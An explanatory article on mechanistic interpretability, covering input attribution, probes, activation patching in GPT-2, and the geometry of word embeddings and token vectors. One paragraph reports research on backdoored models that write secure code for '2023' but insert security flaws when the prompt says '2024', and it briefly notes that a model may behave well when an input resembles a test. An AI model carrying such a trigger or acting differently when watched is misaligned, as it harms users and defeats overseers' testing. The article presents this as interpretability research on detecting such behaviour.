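# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: word embeddings, context in the Transformer, and next-token probability

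## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what is it trying to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its output by studying the numbers inside the network and the operations that connect them. It is part of explainable AI, the broader effort to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most work in the field now deals with language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and nearly all of that work concerns the Transformer, a family of designs introduced in 2017.

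A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Trott uses the prompt "I like my coffee with cream and" in an explainer on mechanistic interpretability. A trained model will give "sugar" a far higher probability than "mercury", and the field tries to explain why.

Anyone with a copy of the model has all its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, and can use them to recompute the probability of "sugar" exactly. But the computation involves millions or billions of multiplications and additions, and hardly any of them means anything to a person on its own. Developers specify how a network learns, but they have to study it after training to find out what it has learned. Trott compares the situation with brain research, where a map of every neuron and connection would help, but a neuroscientist would still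 have to watch the brain at work to learn what the connections do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find it odd for a science that its researchers can measure their object exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part at will, and still don't understand it.

### Three ways to explain "sugar"

The simplest explanations of a prediction identify the words in the prompt that influenced it. A saliency score measures how much the model's score for "sugar" changes when the vector for an input word changes slightly. Other methods delete words. Suppose "sugar" has a probability of 0.40, and deleting "coffee" lowers it to 0.10. Then "coffee" gets a score of 0.30. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, averages this change over all combinations of the other words, so words that matter only together share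 the credit. This requires 128 versions of the seven-word coffee prompt, and for longer texts the software has to sample.

A raw score of this kind combines several reasons for the prediction. The model favours "sugar" partly because a noun fits after "cream and". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a contrastive version, which addresses why the model favours one word over a particular alternative. "Mercury" is also a noun, so comparing "sugar" with "mercury" removes much of the effect of grammar. The primer also lists weaknesses of input attribution. Popular methods give conflicting results, some give nearly the same scores after researchers alter the model, and SHAP can be provably unreliable for predicting what the model would do on a changed input. Even a perfect score would not describe the computation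 inside the model that leads from "coffee" to "sugar".

Researchers use probes to study what information a network contains internally. As the network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which form a vector for each word at each layer. To build a probe, a researcher collects these vectors from one layer for many sentences, labels each sentence by hand (about a drink or not), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier does well on sentences it was not trained on, the layer contains information about drinks. For the coffee prompt, a probe might show that this information has reached the vector of the last word, "and", by the middle of the network.

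A classifier's success at predicting a property from a model's activations would not show that the model uses that property, because later layers may not use the pattern the classifier found. A large enough classifier may even have learned the task by itself, so careful researchers also train one on scrambled labels and compare its accuracy with that of the classifier trained on the real labels.

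A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of the network that raised the score of "sugar" and describes what each one did. In a hypothetical explanation for the coffee prompt, an attention head, a component that copies information between word positions, might bring information about "coffee" and "cream" to the last position. Some units in a later layer would respond to that combination, and their output would raise the score of "sugar". In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced a real explanation for a sentence that puts Mary and John in a shop and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", which the model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". They identified attention heads that keep track of the two names, heads that pick up which name is the subject of the clause, and heads that copy the other name to the output. Unlike a list of important words, this explanation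 implies that disabling those heads should damage the prediction, which anyone with the model can test.

### Its place within explainable AI

Explainable AI has many terms but few settled definitions. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use "explainability" for understanding why a system gave a certain output and "interpretability" for understanding how it works inside, though they acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. They distinguish local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which cover the model's overall behaviour. They also distinguish intrinsically interpretable models, such as a small decision tree that a person can read from top to bottom, from models that need a post-hoc explanation, which is constructed after training. Some post-hoc methods are model-agnostic: they need only inputs and outputs, so they work on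 any model. Others are model-specific and depend on how the model is built.

SHAP is post-hoc and model-agnostic, and a single set of SHAP scores is local. Mechanistic interpretability is also usually post-hoc, but it is model-specific, so a finding about attention heads doesn't apply to a decision tree. Its studies can be global or local. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes studies that look for the parts behind a general ability, such as comparing two numbers, from studies that trace how the model handled one particular prompt. Some work is not purely post-hoc, since some groups now train networks under constraints, such as keeping most weights at zero, to make them easier to analyze.

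Mechanistic interpretability takes a lot of resources, especially researchers' time, and a simpler method is often enough. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives rude answers can test it on sample conversations. The reason to examine a model's internals is that two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, one by a rule that holds generally and the other by a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues add that a model may behave well because the input resembles a test. They also acknowledge that the field's main promise to its funders, that understanding a model makes it safer, remains largely untested.

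### Origins in vision

The name "mechanistic interpretability" comes from Chris Olah, who was then at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Around 2020, machine learning research still focused mainly on images, and interpreting an image classifier usually meant making a saliency map, which highlights the pixels behind a decision. Doubts about this method were growing, and Olah wanted a term to distinguish his work from saliency maps.

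That work had begun in 2018 with attempts to explain single neurons from their weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented the programme to a wider public in *Zoom In*, mostly with examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect these features into circuits that researchers can also understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

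A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or, in a language model, the fact that "dog" names an animal. The network may represent a feature with a single neuron, but more generally it uses a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons. A circuit is a set of features or larger components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task.

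Curve detectors were the leading example. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation, so that together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues had more evidence for this than example pictures. They generated images that made each neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated a picture, one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour in the family started. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves. Each neuron adds up evidence from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, placed along the line where a curve would run. They then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow this method, and it behaved much like the original. Few explanations of neural networks since then have been checked in so many independent ways.

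The same essay reported a problem that has occupied the field ever since. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called "polysemantic", and they prevent researchers from understanding a network one neuron at a time. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could represent 25 different relations. The essay also described its evidence that networks resemble one another as anecdotal, since it consisted of a few low-level features that recurred in several vision models.

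### The argument over the name

In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned from images to language. They described their goal as reverse engineering, like recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and people still use that comparison. The move to language caused trouble because the approach was much less new there than it had been in computer vision.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of their models since at least 2016. They trained probes, studied attention patterns, and found single neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. From 2018 they also had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. The mechanistic interpretability researchers who came later were mostly from outside NLP, and many were motivated by concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Until the middle of 2023 they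 published largely on blogs and forums, and each group missed much of what the other was doing. When the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers recognised much of their own earlier work, including probing, under new names.

Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings of "mechanistic". In its strict technical sense, the word describes work that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network. In a looser technical sense, it covers any work that describes a network's internals. The word also has two social meanings. It can refer to work by people from the newer community, or to all interpretability research, now that the label helps attract students and grants. The social meanings explain some odd classifications. For example, one well-known guide to the field classed activation patching, a technique described below, as mechanistic but credited it to a 2022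 paper that it classed as non-mechanistic. Two papers from 2020 had already used the technique.

Whether probing counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on which technical definition an author uses. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the loose one in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, so they include probing. Barez and colleagues require both a study of internals and a causal claim, so a probe counts only once somebody uses what it found to change the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter still and require a falsifiable, step-by-step account of the causal chain, without gaps, in terms of things that really exist in the network. Much of the field's best-known work falls short of a standard like this, since it usually explains only one part of the path from input to output.

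The disagreement over substance is smaller than the quarrel suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and altering the activation can make the model treat one input as another. A probe tests only whether the information is there, but that can be very useful. Barez and colleagues cite models that experimenters had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, yet simple probes detected almost without error whether the trigger was active. The probes could warn of the behaviour but did not show how the network produced the flaws.

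### From prompt to next word

Any such account has to refer to the parts of a Transformer, so it helps to follow the coffee prompt through one. We will use a "decoder-only" Transformer, which reads text from left to right and predicts what comes next. One example is GPT-2, which researchers still study. Its smallest version has 12 layers and represents each piece of text as a vector of 768 numbers.

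A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words like those in the coffee prompt normally get one token each. A rare name such as "Dursley" may become three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley".

The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is one row of a large table of weights. At this stage, "cream" has the same vector in a sentence about coffee as in one about sunburn. The model also receives information about the order of the tokens.

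From here on every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. The layers never overwrite it. Each one computes something from the current vectors and adds the result:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

An attention head moves information between positions. At "and", it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, uses the weights to mix information from those positions, and adds the result at "and". The head can use information from "coffee" and "cream", but not from any later word. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel (12 in the smallest GPT-2). A later section covers the mathematics.

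The feed-forward layer handles each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the results to get the activations of its neurons. Each neuron then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here the vector for "and", by the unembedding matrix. This produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, for "sugar", "mercury" and every other token.

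A program around the model now chooses a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on "I like my coffee with cream and sugar". Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic explanations, as the field practises them, cover why the model assigned these probabilities but not what happens afterwards. The behaviour of a whole system, including its sampling rule, its tools and perhaps several interacting models, may need a different kind of explanation.

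Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all attention heads and feed-forward layers. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix preserves this sum, so the logit of "sugar" is also a sum, with one term for each component. A researcher can see, for example, that one head contributed +1.2 and another −0.3. Ferrando and colleagues build much of their survey on this decomposition. Transformers also rescale the vectors at several points, in a step called layer normalisation, so the sum is exact only if the researcher treats the scaling factor for the given input as a constant. Newer models change many details, such as how heads share their weights or whether a layer uses all of its feed-forward units for each token, but they keep the additive stream.

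### Observing and intervening

Researchers can observe a model as it runs normally by reading off a head's contribution, training a probe, or plotting which words a head attends to. Observation is easy and a good source of hypotheses, but correlation doesn't establish causation. A head may contribute directly to the score for "sugar" and still matter little, because other parts of the network would compensate if it were removed. Another may add nothing directly to the score but supply information that later steps depend on.

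Researchers intervene on a network by changing something inside it while it runs and observing the effect on the output. The crudest intervention is ablation, which switches a component off by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many other prompts. The average is usually safer because later layers may never receive a vector of zeros in normal operation, so using zeros may make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the component's function.

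Activation patching is more precise. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Trott explains it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Coliseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores all the activations, then runs it on the Coliseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Louvre run. If the model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position to map where the relevant information is in the network. For the coffee prompt, a suitable partner would be "I like my eggs with salt and", which has the same length and grammar, but "pepper" is the likely next word.

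Trott also ran the method on GPT-2, using two texts that differed only in whether John or Mary bought a bottle of milk at the store. Both texts ended with "gave it to", leaving the model to predict the other person's name. In the early layers, patching worked best at the position of the buyer's name, where it amounts to swapping the name in the text. In the later layers, it had little effect there and worked best at the final word, "to". Between those layers, the information about who should get the milk had moved from one position to the other. Trott narrowed this down further by patching single heads. One head in layer 9 pushed the prediction strongly towards the right name, and one in layer 7 pushed it the other way. Trott warns against naming a head after the task that revealed it. The experiment shows what the head does in this example, and its usual function may be much more general.

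## How do word embeddings represent relations between words?

In the coffee example, the model began by looking up an embedding for each token. The best theory of such vectors comes from word embedding models, which are older and much simpler than Transformers. These models learn only one vector for each word and are easier to analyze because they have no attention heads or later layers.

These models are based on the distributional hypothesis, which *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* (2016) quotes as "words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings". For example, "coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup", "hot" and "drink", so a program can detect that the two words are alike just by counting neighbouring words, without being given any definitions.

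### From neighbours to vectors

To count neighbours, a program moves a window through a large body of text, for example five words to either side of the current word, and records every pair of words that appear together. The co-occurrence probability P(i,j) is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) is the overall frequency of word i in those pairs. Words such as "the" appear near almost everything, so a high P(i,j) means little by itself. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares it with the value we would expect if the two words were independent:

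PMI(i,j) = log [ P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Suppose "coffee" makes up 1 in 1,000 words and "cream" 1 in 10,000. If they occurred independently, they would form 1 in 10 million pairs. If they actually form 20 in 10 million, that is 20 times the expected rate, so the PMI is log 20, or about 3. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

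Word2vec, which a team at Google published in 2013, learns vectors by predicting words. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two versions. CBOW ("continuous bag of words") averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the word in the middle. Skip-gram takes the middle word and predicts its neighbours. It gives each word two vectors, v for when it is the middle word and u for when it is a neighbour, and calculates the probability of neighbour o near word i as

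P(o | i) = exp(u_o · v_i) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_i)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The fraction is the softmax function from the coffee example. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the probability of the neighbours that occur. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors because their vectors have to give similar predictions.

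The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which can contain millions of words. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) replaced it with negative sampling, a task that needs less computation. For each real pair, the program draws between 2 and 20 random words, then adjusts the vectors to raise the dot product of the real pair and lower those of the pairs made with the random words. It also skips most occurrences of very frequent words. With both changes, training on a billion words of news took as little as 14 minutes.

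GloVe, from Stanford, starts from the counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argue that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. Their example compares how often various words appear near "ice" and near "steam" in a text of six billion words:

| Nearby word | Probability near "ice" | Probability near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
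| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

The ratio is far from 1 only for the words that distinguish ice from steam. GloVe fits its vectors so that, for every pair of words that occurs in the text,

w_i · u_k + b_i + c_k ≈ log(number of times k appears near i)

where b and c are adjustable constants for each word, and rare pairs count for less in the fit. If we subtract this equation for "steam" from the one for "ice", the result is that (w_ice − w_steam) · u_k should be close to the logarithm of the ratio in the table. That is about +2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas" and almost 0 for "fashion". The difference between two word vectors therefore represents what distinguishes the words.

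Word2vec learns nearly the same thing without building such a table. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) reviews the results that connect the two. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed that, with no limit on the number of entries in each vector, the best solution for word2vec makes the dot product of two words' vectors equal to the words' PMI, up to a constant. Real vectors have a few hundred entries for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the PMI table. They keep approximately its top eigenvectors, the strongest patterns across the whole vocabulary.

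### The analogy test

Researchers usually compare word vectors by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v,w) = v · w / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

An earlier study that Mikolov co-wrote had found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen". In *Efficient Estimation*, Mikolov and colleagues built a test of such analogies with 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are "semantic" (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 are "syntactic" ("great" is to "greater" as "tough" is to what?). They listed word pairs by hand for 14 types of relation and combined the pairs into questions. To answer "a is to a* as b is to what?",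 the program computes a* − a + b from the words' vectors and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only the exact word counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong.

Skip-gram vectors with 300 entries, trained on 783 million words, reached 53.3% accuracy, compared with 24.6% for vectors from an earlier recurrent neural network. With 1,000 entries and six billion words, skip-gram reached 65.6%, and GloVe later reached 75% after training on 42 billion words. A random guess would almost never be right, because the vocabulary can have up to a million words. The errors are often sensible, such as "tapas" for the French counterpart of Japan's sushi. Averaging the difference over ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, which suggests that a single pair gives a noisy estimate of a relation.

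*Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* points out that most questions in the semantic half of the test involve proper names, so this half is narrower than its name suggests. A more serious problem is that the scoring rules bar the program from answering with any of the three words in the question. Mikolov and colleagues mention this rule in parentheses, but the results depend on it.

### What the test really measures

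Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule that excludes the question's own words as answers. Across the whole test, which included questions such as "debug" is to "debugging" as "scream" is to what, the word nearest to the computed point was the third word in the question (here "scream") in 93% of cases and the second ("debugging") in another 5%. So without the rule, king − man + woman usually gives "king".

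Linzen also tried methods that ignore the relation. One simply returned the nearest neighbour of b and got 70% of the plurals right, because "bananas" is close to "banana". Another subtracted the difference instead of adding it and still got 45% of the plurals right. Reversing the questions should not matter if the difference vector represents the relation, but accuracy for American cities fell from 69% for finding a city's state to 17% for finding a city in a given state. This is partly because many cities share a state, so no single difference could lead back to the right city. But accuracy for well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has just one. Some relations did badly even under the usual rule, including currencies and changing adjectives to adverbs.

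A little algebra explains these results. If b* is the right answer, its score is proportional to

b · b* + (a* − a) · (b* − b) + (a* − a) · b

Only the middle term measures whether the two pairs differ in the same direction. The first term measures how similar b and b* are. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured all three terms for 40 relations and found that the first was the largest.

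Parallel differences would not settle the matter either. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even the arrow from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within each relation and compared the results. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two differences from true pairs are more parallel than two differences from shuffled pairs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For word2vec vectors they found:

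| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (plurals, verb forms) | 69% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Word formation (adding "un-") | 16% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
| Facts (capitals, animal sounds) | 20% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 6% | 0.6% | 0.54 |

Accuracy on factual questions does not fall, possibly because the answers to some of them also appear in the question, and the usual rule excludes such answers.

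Even allowing for the criticism, word vectors represent some relations as directions, but much less reliably than the famous equation implies. Word2vec represents grammatical relations by fairly consistent directions. For facts such as capitals, its vectors separate countries from capitals well, but match each country to its own capital only a little better than chance. GloVe does somewhat better on facts, scoring 0.62. A theory of word vectors has to explain why these directions exist, since neither program contains an instruction to produce them.

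### Why vector arithmetic works

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the directions from a simple model of how words co-occur. They treat a word as a list of d yes-or-no attributes, each written as +1 or −1, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. With the two attributes "royal" and "feminine", the words are:

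- king (+1, −1)
- man (−1, −1)
- woman (−1, +1)
- queen (+1, +1)

In the simplest case, where half of all words have each attribute, agreeing on an attribute multiplies how often two words appear together by 1 + s, and disagreeing multiplies it by 1 − s, where s is the strength of the attribute. If s is 0.5 for both royalty and gender, the ratio P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)) for "king" and "queen" is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because they agree on royalty and disagree on gender. "King" and "woman" disagree on both, so their ratio is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

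The logarithm turns this product into a sum. With r for royal and f for feminine, the PMI of any two of these words is

PMI(i,j) ≈ −0.29 + 0.55 r_i r_j + 0.55 f_i f_j

For "king" and "queen" this gives −0.29 + 0.55 − 0.55 = −0.29, which is indeed log 0.75. An embedding has to reproduce the table of PMI values with dot products, and this formula almost dictates how. Each word needs one coordinate for royalty and one for gender, equal to its attributes times √0.55, or about 0.74, plus a constant coordinate that is the same for every word. The arithmetic on the vectors is then the same as the arithmetic on the attributes:

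king − man + woman = (+1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, +1) = (+1, +1) = queen

The same reasoning holds for any number of attributes. Eight attributes allow 2⁸ = 256 different words, so the PMI table has 256 rows and 256 columns, but every row is a combination of nine patterns, a constant and one for each attribute. With d attributes, the table has rank at most d + 1. Nine coordinates per word can therefore reproduce the 256-word table exactly. Each word's vector is an affine function of its attributes, meaning a fixed starting point plus or minus a fixed step for each attribute, so changing any word from masculine to feminine adds the same vector.

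The logarithm is essential here. Without it, the ratio in the two-attribute example is

(1 + 0.5 r_i r_j)(1 + 0.5 f_i f_j) = 1 + 0.5 r_i r_j + 0.5 f_i f_j + 0.25 (r_i f_i)(r_j f_j)

The last term requires an extra coordinate for the product of royalty and gender, which is −1 for "king" and "woman" and +1 for "man" and "queen". On that coordinate, king − man + woman gives −3, while "queen" is at +1, so the analogy fails. An embedding with few dimensions could avoid this by leaving out the product. But when attributes differ in strength, the product of two strong ones can be a stronger pattern than a weak attribute. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has a strength of 0.72, so an embedding would include it long before the third attribute.

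Korchinski and colleagues tested these predictions on Wikipedia, using co-occurrences among 10,000 words. They used the 19,544 questions of Mikolov's test, which they divide into 13 families (the original paper lists 14 types). Vectors from the logarithm of the ratios did better than vectors from the raw ratios. Their accuracy rose as the researchers added coordinates and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. In simulations, the structure also persisted despite random noise and the removal of 85% of the possible words. The second result is relevant to real languages, which have no word for most combinations of attributes.

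The theory also explains a surprising result from Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020). *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* found that co-occurrences of related words, such as "king" and "queen", are not the main source of the regularity, and that analogies persist after researchers remove them from the training text. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Wikipedia table by deleting the entries for matching pairs, and accuracy hardly fell. With eight attributes, a table has 65,536 entries, and removing every pair that differs only in gender changes just 256 of them, so the gender of "queen" can still be inferred from how often the word appears near all the others.

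In the model, the differences between matching pairs are exactly parallel, but in real embeddings they are far from parallel. Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between these differences of about 0.30 for inflection and 0.03 for relations such as synonymy and antonymy. This makes sense if "walk" and "walked" differ in little besides tense, while "hot" and "cold" differ in a different attribute from "up" and "down". Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as "bank", don't fit the model, and that some attributes form hierarchies instead of varying independently.

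### Months in a circle, years on a curve

Many properties are not yes-or-no attributes at all. The months of the year form a cycle, years form a line, and cities have positions on a map. Karkada and colleagues extend the theory to such cases with one main assumption, that the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance between them:

P(i,j) = P(i) P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

January and March should then have the same PMI as June and August. On Wikipedia, this is approximately true for both months and years, and the association falls roughly exponentially with distance.

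For months, each row of the PMI table is the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always waves. If we number the months from 1 to 12 and write θ = 2πm/12 for month m, its vector is, after a suitable rotation and up to an overall scale,

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, …)

This is a Fourier series, a sum of waves with increasing frequencies. The first two coordinates place the months on a circle, with January between December and February and opposite July. The next two go round twice a year and bend the circle into the shape of a saddle. For an exponential fall-off and many evenly spaced points, the amplitudes are

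aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a cycle. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first, and later ones are smaller still. This is why a plot of the two strongest coordinates shows a clean circle.

Years have a beginning and an end, so their waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. The first coordinate runs from the oldest year to the most recent, and the second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together they form an open, horseshoe-shaped curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two World Wars, because so many articles deal with those years that they no longer fit the pattern of the other years.

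The same shapes appear in large language models. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months formed a circle in the predicted order, and the years formed a rippled curve. The match is close, but the evidence is a side-by-side comparison of plots, and the theory predicts the shape of the waves better than their absolute size. Gemma's vectors also contain patterns that the theory doesn't include. The model processes numbers digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar vectors. For American states, the strongest pattern separated names with two tokens, like "New York", from other names, and the researchers excluded it before comparing the remaining patterns with a map.

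The circle of months is as robust as the analogies. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" preserve this order through their associations with the months. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

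### The linear representation hypothesis

Results like these support the linear representation hypothesis, a more general claim about neural networks. In its simple form, the hypothesis is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. The activation vector's position along that direction gives the network's estimate of how strongly the feature is present, and moving the vector along the direction changes that estimate. Olah and colleagues made this assumption for vision models in *Zoom In*, and most methods in mechanistic interpretability depend on some version of it. The directions need not be at right angles, which allows for superposition, covered in the section on feed-forward layers.

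The claim may not extend from word2vec, whose predictions depend on plain dot products, to networks with many non-linear steps. Mikolov and colleagues had some evidence in 2013 that it does, since training highly non-linear recurrent networks on more data also made their vectors more accurate on analogies. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the cause is the statistics of language, which are the same whatever network learns from them. They also cite studies in which large language models used these arrangements in their computations, for example to complete relations between words or to work out which month comes five months after November.

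Months are a known exception to the simple form. No single direction can place twelve months in a cycle, so representing them takes at least two coordinates, which form a circle. On the first coordinate alone, February and October have the same value, because cos 60° = cos 300°. Other researchers have found circles for the days of the week and for colours, and curves for number lines. Hierarchical concepts, such as kinds of animal, have their own geometry, which these theories don't yet explain.

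A linear probe can still read a curved arrangement easily, so the exceptions are milder than they look. A probe for years weights and adds the waves so that their total rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest. Karkada and colleagues prove that for evenly spaced points on a cycle, the squared error of the best linear probe falls at least as fast as roughly 1/r, where r is the number of coordinates it can use. On Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years followed this pattern. For positions on a map, the guarantee is weaker, about 1/√r. A looser version of the hypothesis, in which a feature may occupy a small set of directions instead of one, therefore also covers months and years.

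"May" didn't fit the circle of months properly because it is also a verb, and a word embedding has to combine both uses in a single vector. Karkada and colleagues therefore left it out when they computed the axes for the word vectors. Gemma's representation of "May" was also distorted when the prompt was the bare word. When the word followed "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer until "May" was between April and June.

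## What do a language model's own token vectors contain?

Gemma's vector for "May" starts out as one row of the embedding matrix, the model's lookup table for tokens. This table looks much like a set of word2vec vectors, but a Transformer learns it together with all its other weights, solely by predicting the next token. Word2vec learns from the neighbours on both sides of a word, and its vectors are the final output, whereas a Transformer's layers transform the embeddings further. The embeddings themselves therefore don't have to look meaningful, as long as the layers can use them.

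The rows don't correspond one-to-one with words either. A vocabulary contains pieces of words, punctuation marks and several versions of common words, so "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space in front can each have their own row.

These tables can be very large. The model card of *Kimi K3*, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, lists 7,168 numbers per vector, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. A table of that size has about 1.17 billion weights, or 0.04% of the model's 2.8 trillion. The share is much larger in small models. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the embedding and unembedding matrices hold over 73% of the weights of Pythia 70M, a small research model.

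### Clusters and axes of meaning

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) tested whether embeddings contain information about a word's meaning or only identify the word, leaving the layers to supply its meaning. The study used RoBERTa-base, an older Transformer that learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted its 50,265 embeddings, each with 768 entries, into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors lying close together. They set aside 74 clusters that consisted of symbols, fragments or a few specific words. Of the remaining 126, some grouped words that shared only a feature of spelling or grammar, such as the ending "-ing", but 67 clearly grouped words by meaning. These included clusters for clothing, family members and time zones, and one that contained vampires, monsters and superheroes.

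Anyone who reads 200 lists of words will find themes in some of them, so Grindrod and Grindrod also tested the clusters using ratings that psychologists had collected for thousands of words. In the cluster around "horrible" and "ridiculous", 79% of the rated words scored below 4 for pleasantness, compared with 18% of all rated words. They compared each cluster with 100,000 random sets of words of the same size. In 73 clusters, the mix of ratings for at least one of five properties was one that almost never occurred in the random sets. Concreteness stood out most often, in 60 clusters, and taboo least often, in six, two of which were flukes caused by tiny samples. A cluster may differ in pleasantness only because of another property correlated with it, but the clusters would show no such patterns if the token vectors were arbitrary labels like serial numbers.

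Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for directions in the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms, scaled each pair's difference to length one, and averaged:

d = (1/10) Σ (positive word − negative word) / |positive word − negative word|

A word's score on that scale is the cosine similarity between d and the word's embedding. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the scores of 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people and found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. This is compatible with Fournier and colleagues' result that antonyms in general have no common direction, because all ten pairs used here belong to the same scale.

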